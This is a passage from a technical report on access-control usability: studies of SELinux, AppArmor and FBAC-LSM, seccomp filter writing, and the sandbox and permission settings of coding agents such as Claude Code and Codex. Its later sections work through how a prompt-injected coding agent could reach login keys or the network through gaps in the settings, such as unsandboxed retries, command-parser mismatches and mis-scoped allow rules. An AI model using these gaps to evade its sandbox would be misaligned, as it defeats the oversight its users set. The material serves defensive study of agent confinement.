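Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011), in *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, compared AppArmor with SELinux and their own system, FBAC-LSM (functionality-based application confinement, implemented as a Linux security module). FBAC-LSM users choose "functionalities", which are named bundles of permissions for things a program does, such as "Web Browser" or "Game". A functionality can contain others; for example, "Web Browser" includes "HTTP client", which covers the lower-level permissions for fetching web pages.

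Functionalities also have blanks for the user to fill in, such as the folder for downloads or the hosts the program may contact. The FBAC-LSM tool examines the program's files, suggests suitable functionalities and fills in many of the blanks, all without the user having to run the program first. In the running example, if someone had already written the functionalities, a developer could combine one for editing code with one for installing packages, then enter the project folder and the registry.

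The 39 participants were mainly information technology students, members of a Linux user group and members of a security association. They included Linux administrators and security professionals, but on average participants rated their knowledge of Linux at 3.5 out of 7. Each participant used all three systems, in random order, and the researchers suggested spending no more than about an hour on each. Before using each system, participants watched a video explaining it and another showing how to confine a text editor.

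Participants then had to confine two programs. The first was the Opera web browser, which still had to open web pages, download files and use IRC, a text-chat service. The second was KSirtet, a Tetris-like game supposedly from an untrustworthy website. The researchers had modified it to act as a Trojan horse, a malicious program posing as a harmless one. While the participant played, it tried to reach private files, system settings and the network. The researchers had deliberately loosened the ordinary file permissions, so the participant's policy was often the only barrier.

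To score the policies, the researchers replaced each program with a test program that ran under the participant's policy and tried to access sensitive resources, 23 for the browser and 29 for the game. Each successful access added a point to the participant's "risk exposure", so the worst possible total was 52.

### Which policies worked

| Measure | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
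| Enforced browser policy | 7 of 31 (23%) | 25 of 38 (66%) | 35 of 39 (90%) |
| Unenforced browser policy | 3 of 31 (10%) | 10 of 38 (26%) | 0 of 39 |
| Browser ran under an enforced policy | 3 of 7 (43%) | 14 of 25 (56%) | 34 of 35 (97%) |
| Enforced game policy | 2 of 9 (22%) | 27 of 38 (71%) | 32 of 39 (82%) |
| Mean risk exposure, both programs | 43.0 | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| Mean usability score (SUS) | 34.58 | 54.93 | 70.21 |
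| Mean time, in minutes | 45.2 | 29.3 | 40.1 |

The usability scores come from the System Usability Scale (SUS), a ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100. Schreuders and colleagues used guidelines under which a score below 50 is unacceptable and one above 70 is at least passable. SELinux scored well below the passable range, and FBAC-LSM only just reached it.

A policy is useful only if the system enforces it and the program still runs. For the browser, 3 of 31 participants (10%) achieved both with SELinux, 14 of 38 (37%) with AppArmor and 34 of 39 (87%) with FBAC-LSM. The full task also required IRC to work, which it did under one SELinux policy, 8 AppArmor policies and 19 FBAC-LSM policies. Even with FBAC-LSM, only about half the participants fully succeeded. The FBAC-LSM tool suggested "Web Browser" for Opera but left the user to add "IRC Client".

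The SELinux figures leave out seven machines that froze at start-up, apparently because of rules the participants had written. They also leave out most attempts to confine the game KSirtet. Fedora, the version of Linux that the researchers used for SELinux, already had rules for KSirtet, which gave no protection against any of the threats in the test but conflicted with any new policy. The command-line tools reported the conflict so obscurely that most participants missed it, as did the researchers while preparing the study. The conflict stopped 22 people from creating a policy for the game before the researchers fixed it. This spoiled part of the comparison, but the researchers' failure to notice the problem is also good evidence of SELinux's obscurity.

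It is unclear how many people the risk scores cover. The paper refers to the nine participants who took part after the researchers fixed the conflict. But the researchers report a statistic of 36.32, which requires at least 19 people, because for three systems it cannot exceed twice the number of people. The averages in the paper's appendix, which cover all usable machines, add up to about 46 for SELinux, 29 for AppArmor and 19 for FBAC-LSM. The ranking is the same, but the gap between AppArmor and FBAC-LSM shrinks from 16 points to 10.

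### Policies left unenforced

Fourteen participants using AppArmor and four using SELinux created a policy that was not enforced. The participants had watched videos about enforcement, but Schreuders and colleagues think many of them did not realise their policies were off.

SELinux's graphical tool created an incomplete policy in a mode that only logs violations. Participants then had to generate more rules at the command line, edit a file by hand to turn on enforcement, and compile and load the result. Some forgot to edit the file. Others were uncomfortable with the command line and stopped after the graphical part, so they never had a working policy.

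AppArmor's graphical tool could also leave a profile in complain mode, depending on how the user exited the tool. FBAC-LSM enforced new policies by default and displayed their status in its main window, and none of its policies ended up unenforced. AppArmor and SELinux could adopt the same default without changing their policy languages.

### Tighter policies that broke the browser

Among the 23 people who had enforced browser policies in both AppArmor and FBAC-LSM, the AppArmor policies were tighter, exposing an average of 4.65 of the 23 resources, compared with 7.83 for FBAC-LSM. But only 57% of those AppArmor policies let the browser run, compared with 96% of the FBAC-LSM policies.

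A policy that blocks everything gets a perfect risk score, so some of AppArmor's advantage may come from profiles that broke the browser. The researchers do not give separate scores for the profiles that worked. They expect people to disable a policy that stops their programs from working. Morris had made a similar complaint about AppArmor, quoting a user who had to turn it off to get a mail server to start.

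FBAC-LSM's looser score had two identifiable causes, both in its "Web Browser" functionality. The functionality allowed very broad network access to support an old form of file transfer, and a mistake in it let Opera read files belonging to Firefox, another browser. The researchers had written both permissions into the functionality, and participants who selected it granted them without seeing them.

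Opera was behaving normally while participants built their policies, so approving everything it did was a reasonable strategy. It worked badly for the game.

### Clicking "Allow"

AppArmor had participants review the game's actions one at a time, and some clicked "Allow" as fast as they could. Schreuders and colleagues believe this is why AppArmor was the quickest system to use. Participants still rated FBAC-LSM the most time-efficient.

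The Trojan game made conspicuous requests, including one to read the shadow file, which contains the scrambled passwords of every account on the machine. According to the paper's text, 74% of participants with an enforced AppArmor policy let the game read this file, compared with 6% for FBAC-LSM. But these percentages have different bases. According to the appendix, the 74% is 28 of all 38 AppArmor machines, including 11 that had no enforced policy for the game. The 6% matches 2 of the 32 enforced FBAC-LSM policies. If the shadow file was readable on all 11 machines without an enforced policy, then 17 of the 27 enforced AppArmor policies (63%) allowed the access, and the gap between the tools is a little smaller than reported but still very large.

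Experience did not reliably help, since those who noticed nothing suspicious included doctoral students in computing, security professionals and Linux administrators. Several participants relied on the severity ratings that AppArmor displayed beside some requests, but many found the ratings ambiguous or missing.

The researchers encouraged participants to keep the profile in enforce mode while they developed it. Few did, because an incomplete profile often makes a program quit, and each new rule may only let it run until the next refusal. The few experienced users the researchers saw trying this still failed to restrict the game's malicious activity. FBAC-LSM users decided what a game should do without looking at what this game had done, so the Trojan's behaviour did not shape the policy. Under the policies that were enforced, the game could reach an average of 14.54 of the 29 resources with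 AppArmor and 6.04 with FBAC-LSM.

A hijacked coding agent is more like the Trojan than the browser, because it may take actions during the learning run that the policy should block. It could be even harder to review. A game has no obvious reason to read system files, but a coding agent legitimately reads hundreds of files and starts many programs, so a reviewer might easily miss one bad request among them. The study did not test this.

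### How administrators respond to denials

Learning mode gives people a routine for dealing with refused accesses, which administrators often lack. Xu and colleagues found that many misconfigurations came from trial and error, in which administrators kept changing settings until a denial went away. They argue that poor feedback from the software is a fundamental reason for this. *Multiview* and *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* both cite Xu and colleagues' finding that 38.1% of the access-denied problems in their study, which used online forums and mailing lists, ended with a change that granted too much.

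Advice from other people can make a system less secure. Shen and colleagues describe a user of the Apache web server who asked how to fix a denial and was told, in the answer with the most votes, to turn off Apache's access control entirely. They also built a tool that shows an administrator several ways to clear a denial and what else each would permit. In a test with 20 professionals and graduate students, the tool cut the share of insecure fixes from 44.0% to 2.0%.

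In five widely used server programs, between 14.1% and 64.7% of the places in the code that refuse access produced no log message by default. The logging study proposed that log messages identify who was refused, what they tried to do and which object they tried to use. Current versions of AppArmor already log all three details. Its graphical tool in 2009 displayed each request for review, but participants still approved the Trojan's requests.

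The administrators in the logging study knew that the refused user should have access, and needed to find the smallest change that would restore it. But someone reviewing an AppArmor profile has to decide whether the program should have the access at all. A better log message can identify the shadow file, but the reviewer still has to judge whether a game needs to read it.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

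The researchers had an interest in the outcome. Schreuders proposed the FBAC model in *Functionality-based application confinement*, a doctoral thesis that McGill and Payne supervised and that included the usability study. The three researchers took precautions, such as not telling participants who had made FBAC-LSM and asking four pilot participants whether any of the materials seemed biased. But they also chose the tasks, and FBAC-LSM already had functionalities for the two programs involved, a web browser and a game. A program that fitted no existing functionality would have been a harder test. Still, FBAC-LSM's suggestions were imperfect for both programs. For the game, KSirtet, it suggested "Network Game" as well as "Game", although KSirtet did not need the network.

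The tools are also old. Participants used Fedora 11 and openSUSE 11.1, from around 2009, so the usability scores may not apply to current software. The result about learning mode is more likely to still apply, because AppArmor's 2026 manual describes the same cycle of running a program unrestrained and then reviewing its actions.

For this report's question, the comparison's biggest weakness is that the three systems differed in their interfaces, defaults and ways of producing rules as well as in their languages. FBAC-LSM had a graphical tool for the whole process, while SELinux users had to finish at the command line. AppArmor and SELinux users built policies from a program's behaviour, while FBAC-LSM users started from the program's purpose. A fairer test of language would give people the same interface for all three, or have FBAC-LSM's tool write AppArmor profiles.

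Unenforced policies probably came mostly from the tools' defaults, and the Trojan's success under AppArmor mostly from learning mode, so neither result shows that path rules are a bad policy language. SELinux's broad labels are more of a language problem. Schreuders and colleagues note that files in a user's home folder usually have broad labels. A policy author could define narrower labels but would then have to write more rules.

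### Whether SELinux was the right tool to test

SELinux's defenders could object that the study tested it on the wrong users. Four years before the study appeared, Morris wrote that SELinux policy "was never intended to be developed by users." He compared it to assembly language, which programmers rarely write by hand, and argued that most people should use simpler languages built on top of it. He attributed the complexity to the operating system and its programs, so he thought replacing labels with paths would not remove it.

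Schreuders and colleagues accept part of this, concluding that SELinux is better suited to system-wide policies that experts write and maintain. But they point out that it's also installed on many personal computers, where it may be the only tool of its kind, so they think its poor results with ordinary users still matter. The device makers' policies show that experts don't always succeed with it either.

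FBAC-LSM is close to what Morris recommended, because it puts simpler choices on top of detailed rules. Its results suggest that this can work for ordinary users, at least when someone else has written suitable functionalities for their programs. It also makes users depend on whoever wrote those functionalities. The mistake that exposed Firefox's files affected nearly every participant's browser policy, although a single correction to the "Web Browser" functionality would have fixed it for all of them.

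## System-call filters and how experienced developers write them

Seccomp, short for "secure computing", is a Linux feature that lets a program give up system calls it does not need. Its policies, called filters, are usually part of the program's own code, so they are written by programmers who know the program well, unlike the students and administrators who struggled with SELinux and AppArmor.

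A filter is essentially a list of system calls, of which Linux has more than 300. The language is simple, but it is hard to work out which calls a program will make and what each one permits.

### How a filter decides

According to Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, the official manual page, filtering works as follows:

1. The program sets a flag that stops it from gaining extra rights by starting a privileged program. A process with administrator rights can skip this step.
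2. The program gives the kernel a filter, written as a short series of BPF instructions.
3. Whenever the program makes a system call, the kernel first runs the filter on a small record. The record contains the call's number, the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call and up to six arguments.
4. The filter returns an action. It can allow the call, make it fail with an error or kill the process. It can also allow the call and log it, or leave the decision to a supervisor, which is a separate program.

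In plain words, a small filter could look like this:

```
if the architecture is not x86-64               kill the process
if the call is read, close or exit_group        allow
if the call is write and argument 1 is 1 or 2   allow
for any other call                              return an error
```

The first argument of `write` is the number of an open file. Numbers 1 and 2 normally stand for the program's output and its error messages, so a filter that allows only those two lets the program print text but not write to other open files. The filter itself is BPF code, which resembles assembly language, though the libseccomp library can generate it from simpler instructions.

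A process can add filters later but cannot remove or loosen the ones it has. If several filters return different results, the kernel applies the most restrictive one. Any program the process starts runs under the same filters, so a filter on an agent's shell covers every compiler and test runner the shell launches.

### Why a filter cannot protect the login keys

In the running example, the agent may open files in the project folder but not the developer's login keys. Seccomp cannot express this rule. When a program opens a file, it passes the kernel a pointer, the memory address where the path is stored. The filter can read the pointer but not the path. Edge (2020) explains in *Seccomp and deep argument inspection* that this restriction prevents a race in which a program changes the path after the filter checks it but before the kernel uses it.

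A filter that lets the agent open its source code also lets it open the keys, because the file path is behind a pointer that the filter cannot follow. The host's address is also behind a pointer, so the filter can block all new connections or allow them all, but it cannot allow the package registry while blocking an attacker's server.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes seccomp as a tool that sandbox developers can use to reduce the amount of kernel code a program can reach, and states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." An over-permissive filter does not expose the login keys by itself, but it gives the agent more ways to reach a flaw in the kernel. Kang, Marin and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, give the example of a flaw in the `waitid` call that let attackers escape from a container.

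Agent sandboxes therefore combine seccomp with other mechanisms. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock enforces fixed file rules with Landlock, a Linux module that lets a program restrict its own access to files and folders. It uses seccomp to block some system calls outright and send others to a supervisor, which can decide based on what the agent is doing.

The supervisor can read the path from the agent's memory, but this brings back the race, because the kernel reads the path again after the supervisor approves the call, and a hostile agent may have changed it by then. In *RFC PATCH 0/3 seccomp*, a proposal to the Linux kernel's developers, Wang (2026) suggests that the kernel keep the copy the supervisor checked and use that copy to carry out the call. Wang argues that without this change, a supervisor that lacks administrator rights can safely refuse a call or allow it unconditionally, but cannot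 safely allow it based on its path.

A rule that matches a system call by its number can also permit more than it appears to. Edge reports concern among kernel developers about io_uring, which lets programs queue operations in memory for the kernel to carry out. These operations, which include opening files and making connections, bypass the usual system calls. A filter could therefore refuse the ordinary call for opening files and still permit the same action through io_uring. The filter's author would notice this only if they knew about io_uring.

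### Why the needed calls are hard to list

Programmers rarely make system calls directly. They use library functions, whose names sometimes differ from those of the system calls they make. In the GNU C library (glibc), which most Linux programs use, the function `exit` makes the call `exit_group`, and `fork` makes the call `clone`. A developer who lists the functions in the source code will therefore get some of the calls wrong.

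The system calls behind a function can also change. *Seccomp implications for glibc wrapper function changes* (2017), a mailing-list message, describes a filter that stopped working on a system with a newer version of glibc. It traces the failure to the `open` function, which had switched from the `open` call to the newer `openat`. After that change, an allowlist that named only `open` would stop the program from opening files, while a denylist that named only `open` would no longer block the function and would give no error.

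Filters therefore need maintenance even if the program stays the same. On Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, someone asked why crashes had to be fixed one by one over such a long time. The explanation was that the allowlist has to keep up with changes in both the library and the kernel.

The same system-call number can stand for different calls on different processor architectures, and some processors accept more than one numbering scheme. The kernel documentation says the biggest pitfall is checking a call's number without checking the architecture, because a program may then be able to get around the filter. Library functions can also make different calls on different architectures, so a filter that works on a developer's laptop may break the program on a server.

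Many system calls come from code that the developer did not write. In *Sandboxing*, Kelly and Fuh (2025) ran zlib, a widely used compression library, under seccomp's strictest mode, which allows little more than reading, writing and exiting. Compressing data needs only those operations, but loading a library and allocating memory both make forbidden calls, so they had to build zlib into the program file and replace the standard memory allocator with their own.

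Developers often deal with these problems by tracing, which means running the program and recording every system call it makes, commonly with `strace`. Seccomp's log action can do the same job, much like AppArmor's learning mode. But some functions, such as those that read the clock, can run without entering the kernel on one machine and make a system call on another. A trace from the first machine will not show that call, so a filter based on the trace will block it on the second.

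### Seven developers and a 115-line program

In *Playing in the Sandbox*, presented at the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS), Alhindi and Hallett (2025) tested how well experienced developers cope with these difficulties. Seven developers who had worked with seccomp each had one hour to write a filter for the same 115-line program.

Six of the filters worked, but no two were alike. They listed between 9 and 27 system calls for the same small program. Part of the difference could come from where the developers installed the filter, because a filter that starts later in the program has fewer calls to allow. It could also come from how much each developer was willing to allow.

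Two of the filters allowed 15 calls that the program did not need. One of these calls starts new programs, which helps an attacker who has taken over a process, although the new programs would still run under the filter. Some filters also left out exit and restart calls that the program needed.

Only one developer restricted the arguments of any call. The others filtered by call number alone, so they used little of seccomp's expressiveness. Allowing `write` for every open file is much easier than allowing it only for the log, and the program works equally well either way.

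One of the expert participants had ChatGPT write the filter. One filter is too little evidence to estimate how often language models make mistakes, but other researchers have measured this.

Alhindi and Hallett's study shows that experienced developers can write working filters that are far too wide, and that they disagree about what a very simple program needs. The sample is too small to give reliable rates. If the seven developers were a random sample, six successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%. The study also had no comparison group, such as developers confining the same program with another tool, so it cannot show that seccomp causes more errors than a simpler language would.

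### A trace that was too wide and too narrow

One faulty filter in the study was copied from a single trace. It allowed calls that the program made only while starting up, but missed a call that the program made only later, when it rotated its log by setting aside the full one and starting a new one.

| Stage | In the trace? | Needed once the filter is on? | Result of copying the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
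| Start-up | Yes | No | Allows unneeded calls |
| Ordinary logging | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Log rotation | No | Yes | Blocks a needed call |

The trace includes start-up calls because `strace` normally launches the program and records from the beginning. The first entry is `execve`, which starts the program, followed by the calls that load libraries and set up memory. But a program that installs its own filter has finished most of this work before the filter takes effect, so the filter does not need to allow it.

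Running the trace for longer would fix only one of the two errors. Eventually the log would fill up, and the missing call would appear in the trace. But the start-up calls would still be there, because a longer recording only adds calls. To remove them, the developer has to ignore every call made before the filter takes effect.

A developer testing this filter for a few minutes would probably notice neither error. The extra permissions cause no failures, and the missing call matters only when the log fills up, perhaps weeks after release. The program might then crash, or it might ignore the error and let the log keep growing. According to the manual page, such bugs can be hard to find in testing if they occur in rarely used parts of a program.

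Repeating the trace helps, but rare events need a surprising number of runs. If a program rotates its log in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n traces all miss the rotation is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the log rotates in one run out of 50. A single trace has a 98% chance of missing the rotation, and there is still a 36% chance that 50 traces all miss it. A developer would need 149 traces to bring that chance below 5%. Forcing a rotation during the trace would be much quicker, but the developer would first have to realise that rotation might need different system calls.

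### What Linux packages do

*Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2024), an earlier study by the same researchers, examined how often developers use such tools. In 2023, they searched the source code of packages for four operating systems and found seccomp in 406 Debian packages and 396 Fedora packages. This was less than 1% of the packages in each system, although many others depended on a package that used seccomp.

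The 802 packages represent fewer than 802 separate programs, because Debian and Fedora distribute much of the same software and 97 of Debian's 406 packages were versions of the Firefox browser. The search covered only certain kinds of source file, mainly C and C++.

Among packages with seccomp filters, 82% in Debian and 79% in Fedora checked arguments, compared with one developer out of seven in the later study. The multiple versions of Firefox could explain some of this gap, and so could time, because an established project can improve its filter over years while the participants had an hour. Either way, the later study's low figure does not mean that developers never use seccomp's finer controls.

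Some developers copy a filter list instead of writing their own. Alhindi and Hallett found that three packages (ansilove, bdf2sf and logswan) shared similar filter code. Flatpak, a system for distributing desktop applications, had copied its denylist from another project, which had drawn on a third. The researchers saw no faults in the copied code but were concerned about the practice. A list that fits one program may be too permissive for another, and a denylist becomes outdated as the kernel gains new calls.

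### Pledge, Unveil and Capsicum

The other two systems in the study, OpenBSD and FreeBSD, have different tools. In OpenBSD, a program uses Pledge to declare the groups of actions it will need, called promises. For example, the `stdio` promise covers 69 system calls for basic input and output. By default, the kernel kills a program that goes beyond its promises. OpenBSD's Unveil limits a program to named files and folders, with separate permissions to read, write, execute, and create or remove. FreeBSD's Capsicum stops a program from opening files by path. The program keeps the files and connections it already has, and each can have its own limits.

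Alhindi and Hallett compared how much code the program gmid needed for each approach. Gmid is a server for Gemini, a protocol similar to the web's but simpler. The program's developer wrote 549 lines for seccomp, 96 for Pledge and Unveil together, and 28 for Capsicum.

These figures measure effort, not errors, and the three versions did not provide the same protection. gmid sometimes runs scripts, which may need more permissions than the server itself. Under seccomp and Capsicum, the scripts would inherit the server's restrictions, so the developer split gmid into two processes and left the one that ran scripts outside the sandbox. Pledge and Unveil do not pass restrictions on to the scripts, so the developer could confine both processes.

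DevSecFlops' *source code sandboxing* (2025), a survey of sandboxing tools, also found seccomp more demanding. The manuals a developer has to read for seccomp were about seven times as long as those for the OpenBSD and FreeBSD tools, and the difference in the code needed for a minimal sandbox was even greater. The survey judged that seccomp requires considerable upkeep in OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program. These are signs of difficulty, but a long manual does not necessarily lead to bad policies.

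The extra work can produce a tighter policy. The network tool arping has a seccomp filter that allows only nine calls and restricts the arguments of several. Its OpenBSD version uses two Pledge promises, one of which covers 69 calls, and its Unveil rule covers the entire file system. But the developer of xwallpaper, which sets desktop backgrounds, used seccomp to imitate Pledge and listed all 69 calls of the `stdio` promise, which made the policy longer than the simple Pledge one but no tighter.

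Unveil suits the running example better than seccomp because it can distinguish the project folder from the login keys. But the feature that helped gmid would be dangerous for an agent, because a developer who confined only the agent's main process with Pledge and Unveil could leave the shell commands it launched without those limits.

### Filters for work that keeps changing

The program in the SOUPS study was fixed, and a developer could read all 115 lines of it. A coding agent may run a compiler, a package installer, and then a script it has just written, so some permissions that were mistakes in the study are necessary for an agent. For example, an agent cannot run shell commands without `execve`, and each new program has to make its own start-up calls under the agent's filter.

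The filter also has to cover every program the agent might use. A trace of one bug fix shows which calls that fix needed, but the next task may involve another programming language or test tool. The log rotation calculation was based on a constant chance of rotation from run to run. An agent's tasks change, so even a large collection of old traces may be of little use in predicting which calls the next task will need.

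Ordinary server software already has this problem on a smaller scale. Kang and colleagues ran 15 popular container images under different settings and workloads. They found 11% more system calls when they varied the settings and 22% more when they varied the workload. Redis, a database, needed three additional calls for ordinary reading and writing, including calls that save data to disk. A filter built from a trace of an idle Redis server would refuse those calls as soon as people began using the server.

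Kang and colleagues excluded general-purpose images, such as Ubuntu and Python, because they considered it infeasible to narrow the permissions of software with no specific job. Coding agents often need this kind of environment. The researchers also assumed that no attack takes place while they record a container's behaviour. A prompt injection could break that assumption for an agent, as it can in AppArmor's learning mode.

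Static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, avoids the problem of untested behaviour but produces lists that are too long. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) proposes using static analysis to make the list and test runs to check the doubtful calls. This could tighten the filter for a known compiler or package installer, but it cannot analyse a script the agent has not yet written.

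A developer could instead choose a broad filter that rarely breaks anything. Docker, a widely used container system, does this by default and blocks only 44 of the more than 300 available calls. *SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) reports that most applications in production also set an overly permissive filter at start-up and rarely change it. The paper attributes this to limited knowledge of the calls a program makes, the effort of restructuring the program and pressure to release software quickly.

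Changing the filter between stages of a program would allow fewer system calls at any one time. Rossi and colleagues built a tool that does this for conventional programs. The developer marks where each stage begins in the code, and the tool records which calls each stage makes. During normal use, the tool applies the current stage's filter and can block unexpected jumps between stages. In one of its modes, a later stage can make calls that were blocked in an earlier one, which seccomp itself does not permit.

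An agent's model chooses the order of its work as it runs, so the code may have no place to mark a transition. But Wang and Zheng point out that the sandbox can detect some transitions, such as from installing packages to running tests, because each new program starts with `execve`. With ordinary seccomp, the sandbox could then add a tighter filter for the tests. If the tests revealed a missing package, the filter could not be loosened for that process, so the sandbox would have to start the installer in a new process from outside the filter.

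## Settings files of coding agents and how their rules are read

Developers who use coding agents usually write a short settings file, which the agent's software translates into operating-system limits. They rarely write seccomp filters or AppArmor profiles themselves. Morris had recommended a similar approach for SELinux, with a simpler language on top of its difficult policy language. Developers no longer have to list system calls, but they must predict how the software will translate each line of the settings file.

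### From a settings file to enforcement

Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, both divide the work among three layers.

A coding agent's software applies permission rules before an action runs. In Claude Code, these rules cover every kind of action, including the built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages. Claude Code splits shell input into separate commands and compares each with the rules. Anthropic warns that a rule against a command covers the form in which the model usually writes it and is not a security boundary around the program. Li (2026) found in *ParseGap* that agents' command checkers interpret some commands differently from the shells that run them.

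The second layer is the operating-system sandbox, which restricts a running command and every process it starts. On macOS, both agents use Seatbelt, a built-in framework that runs a program under a profile of permitted actions. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, a tool that gives a program its own restricted view of the files and the network. Codex adds a seccomp filter by default and, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*, uses Landlock only on machines where bubblewrap is not enough. Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, uses Landlock and seccomp on Linux. All three products generate these low-level policies themselves, so most developers never see them.

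The third layer is a network proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays connections. It receives the name of the host and can look it up in a list, so unlike a seccomp filter, it can distinguish the package registry from an attacker's server.

The vendors have chosen different defaults:

| Part | Claude Code (October 2026) | Codex on a developer's machine (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Off | On |
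| Where sandboxed commands can write | The working folder and a temporary folder | The working folder and temporary folders |
| Network for sandboxed commands | Only through the proxy | None |
| Network proxy | On whenever the sandbox is on | Off |

The last two rows matter to a Codex user who needs the registry. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, one setting turns on the network and another turns on the proxy, and the domain list takes effect only when both are on. With only the proxy on, commands still have no network access. If the proxy is off and a developer changes the one line that turns on the network to make an installation work, commands can reach any host.

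Codex also runs as a cloud service, which splits each task into two phases. A setup phase can use the network to install libraries, and the agent then works offline by default. This split avoids leaving the registry reachable while the tests run, but it doesn't help if the agent later needs another library. The service also removes stored passwords and keys before the agent starts.

The default settings restrict reading less than any other action. In August 2026, Cursor's agent could read files outside the project without approval unless the user chose a stricter setting. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for Codex users, warned that as of April 2026 Codex could read almost anything on the computer regardless of how it was configured. The guide does not establish the cause, which could have been a defect or settings that did not mean what the people who wrote them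 thought.

### The running example in Claude Code

A developer could write the policy for the running example in `~/.claude/settings.json`, the user's personal settings file:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(~/.ssh/**)", "WebFetch", "WebSearch"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["registry.example.org"],
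      "strictAllowlist": true
    }
  }
}
```

Sandboxed commands can write to whatever folder the developer started Claude Code in. The file doesn't specify this folder, so starting Claude Code in the home folder would give the agent write access to much more without any change to the file.

Suppose a prompt injection makes the agent try to read a login key. What happens depends on how it tries:

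1. If the agent uses its built-in Read tool, Claude Code finds the deny rule and refuses. The sandbox plays no part, because the Read tool runs outside it.
2. If the agent uses a shell command that names the file, such as `cat`, Claude Code recognises the command and applies the same deny rule.
3. If the agent runs a test script that opens the file, the text of the command is only `npm test`, and no deny rule matches it. The script starts inside the sandbox and asks to open the key. The operating system refuses, because Claude Code has copied the deny rule into the sandbox's configuration.

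With the sandbox off, the third attempt would succeed. Claude Code copies rules into the sandbox but not out of it. An entry in `denyRead`, the sandbox's own list of unreadable paths, would stop the script but, as Anthropic points out, not the Read tool. A developer could reasonably expect the two lists to be equivalent.

Network requests go through a proxy. When the agent runs `npm install`, Claude Code by default starts the command without asking, because the sandbox will contain it. Claude Code has set variables that direct `npm` to the proxy, which finds the registry in `allowedDomains`, checks that the name does not resolve to the developer's own machine, and connects. If an installed package then tries to contact another host, the proxy refuses the request, and the sandbox blocks any attempt to connect without the proxy.

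That refusal depends on `strictAllowlist`. Without it, Claude Code normally asks the user or a second model whether to allow an unlisted host. In the mode that skips permission prompts, it allows the connection, so the list of allowed domains blocks nothing. Claude Code also ignores `strictAllowlist` in a project's settings files, so if the developer moved these lines there unchanged to share them with colleagues, the refusals would stop.

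The `WebFetch` line is there because the built-in tool for fetching web pages does not use the sandbox's domain list. Denying `WebFetch(domain:*)` would also cover every address, but Claude Code adds the domains in such rules to the sandbox's lists too, so every host, including the registry, would end up on the sandbox's denied list.

The file still permits more than the task needs. Sandboxed commands can read everything outside the key folder, and Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to protect. The `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting would come closer to least privilege. The proxy also relies on the host name the program supplies and does not normally inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic therefore warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data leave the sandbox.

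### The same policy in Codex

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing "permission profiles", which put file and network rules in one place. The running example would look like this:

```toml
default_permissions = "bugfix"

[permissions.bugfix]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.bugfix.filesystem]
"~/.ssh" = "deny"

[permissions.bugfix.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.bugfix.network.domains]
"registry.example.org" = "allow"
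```

The second block starts from a built-in profile that lets commands write in the project, then protects the keys and allows network access to one host. A newcomer could probably explain most of these lines correctly.

However, if the older setting `sandbox_mode` appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex uses the older settings instead of the profile, and the rule for the login keys has no effect. Someone who reviewed only the profile would not notice the problem.

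It is also unclear what happens if the developer enables the network but leaves out the last block. OpenAI writes that commands get full network access by default once the network is on. But according to the reference table in the same document, Codex blocks requests to domains if there are no "allow" entries. Both could be true if an absent list and an empty list have different effects, but the document does not specify whether they do.

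Codex has a separate language for commands, and there the word "allow" has a meaning that a Claude Code user would not expect. A developer who is tired of approving the test command might write:

```python
prefix_rule(pattern = ["npm", "test"])
```

According to OpenAI's *Rules*, a rule with no stated decision defaults to "allow", which means Codex runs the command outside the sandbox without asking. The developer wanted fewer interruptions, but this one-line rule is over-permissive because it lets the tests read the login keys and contact any host, despite the profile.

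Claude Code has a milder version of this problem. An allow rule normally only skips the approval prompt, and the command still runs in the sandbox. But when a command fails in the sandbox, the model may retry it outside, and a matching allow rule approves the retry too. The running example prevents this by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false.

### Which rule wins

Neither agent has a single way of resolving conflicts:

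| Rules | When two rules conflict |
|---|---|
| Claude Code permission rules | Deny beats ask, and ask beats allow, however narrow each rule is |
| Claude Code sandbox read lists | The narrower path wins |
| Codex file rules | The narrower path wins; for the same path, deny wins |
| Codex domain rules | Deny wins |
| Codex command rules | The strictest decision wins |

Claude Code can treat the same intent differently in its sandbox lists and its permission rules. In the sandbox lists, denying `~/` and allowing `~/project` leaves the project accessible but blocks the rest of the home folder. The equivalent permission rules, `Read(~/**)` under "deny" and `Read(~/project/**)` under "allow", would stop the Read tool from opening the project. Both pairs can appear in the same file. Reeder and colleagues found large differences in accuracy when they changed only how a system resolved conflicts,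 so mixing conventions is likely to cause mistakes, though nobody has tested this with these agents.

Most of these conventions favour refusal, so a rule that surprises its author will usually block access, which is safer than allowing it. Under the narrower-path convention, a rule's author can unexpectedly block or allow access, since a specific rule in one place can reopen part of a folder that a broader rule closed.

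### Wildcards, slashes and ignored rules

An asterisk has several meanings in a Claude Code settings file. In a command rule, it stands for any text, including spaces, so `Bash(git *)` covers every git command, while `Bash(git log *)` covers only `git log`. The space before the asterisk matters because `Bash(ls *)` matches only `ls`, while `Bash(ls*)` also matches other programs whose names begin with those letters. In a file path, one asterisk matches within a single folder level, and two match across levels. In a web address, `*.example.org` covers all subdomains but not `example.org` itself, and `example.*` affects the fetching tool but not the sandbox.

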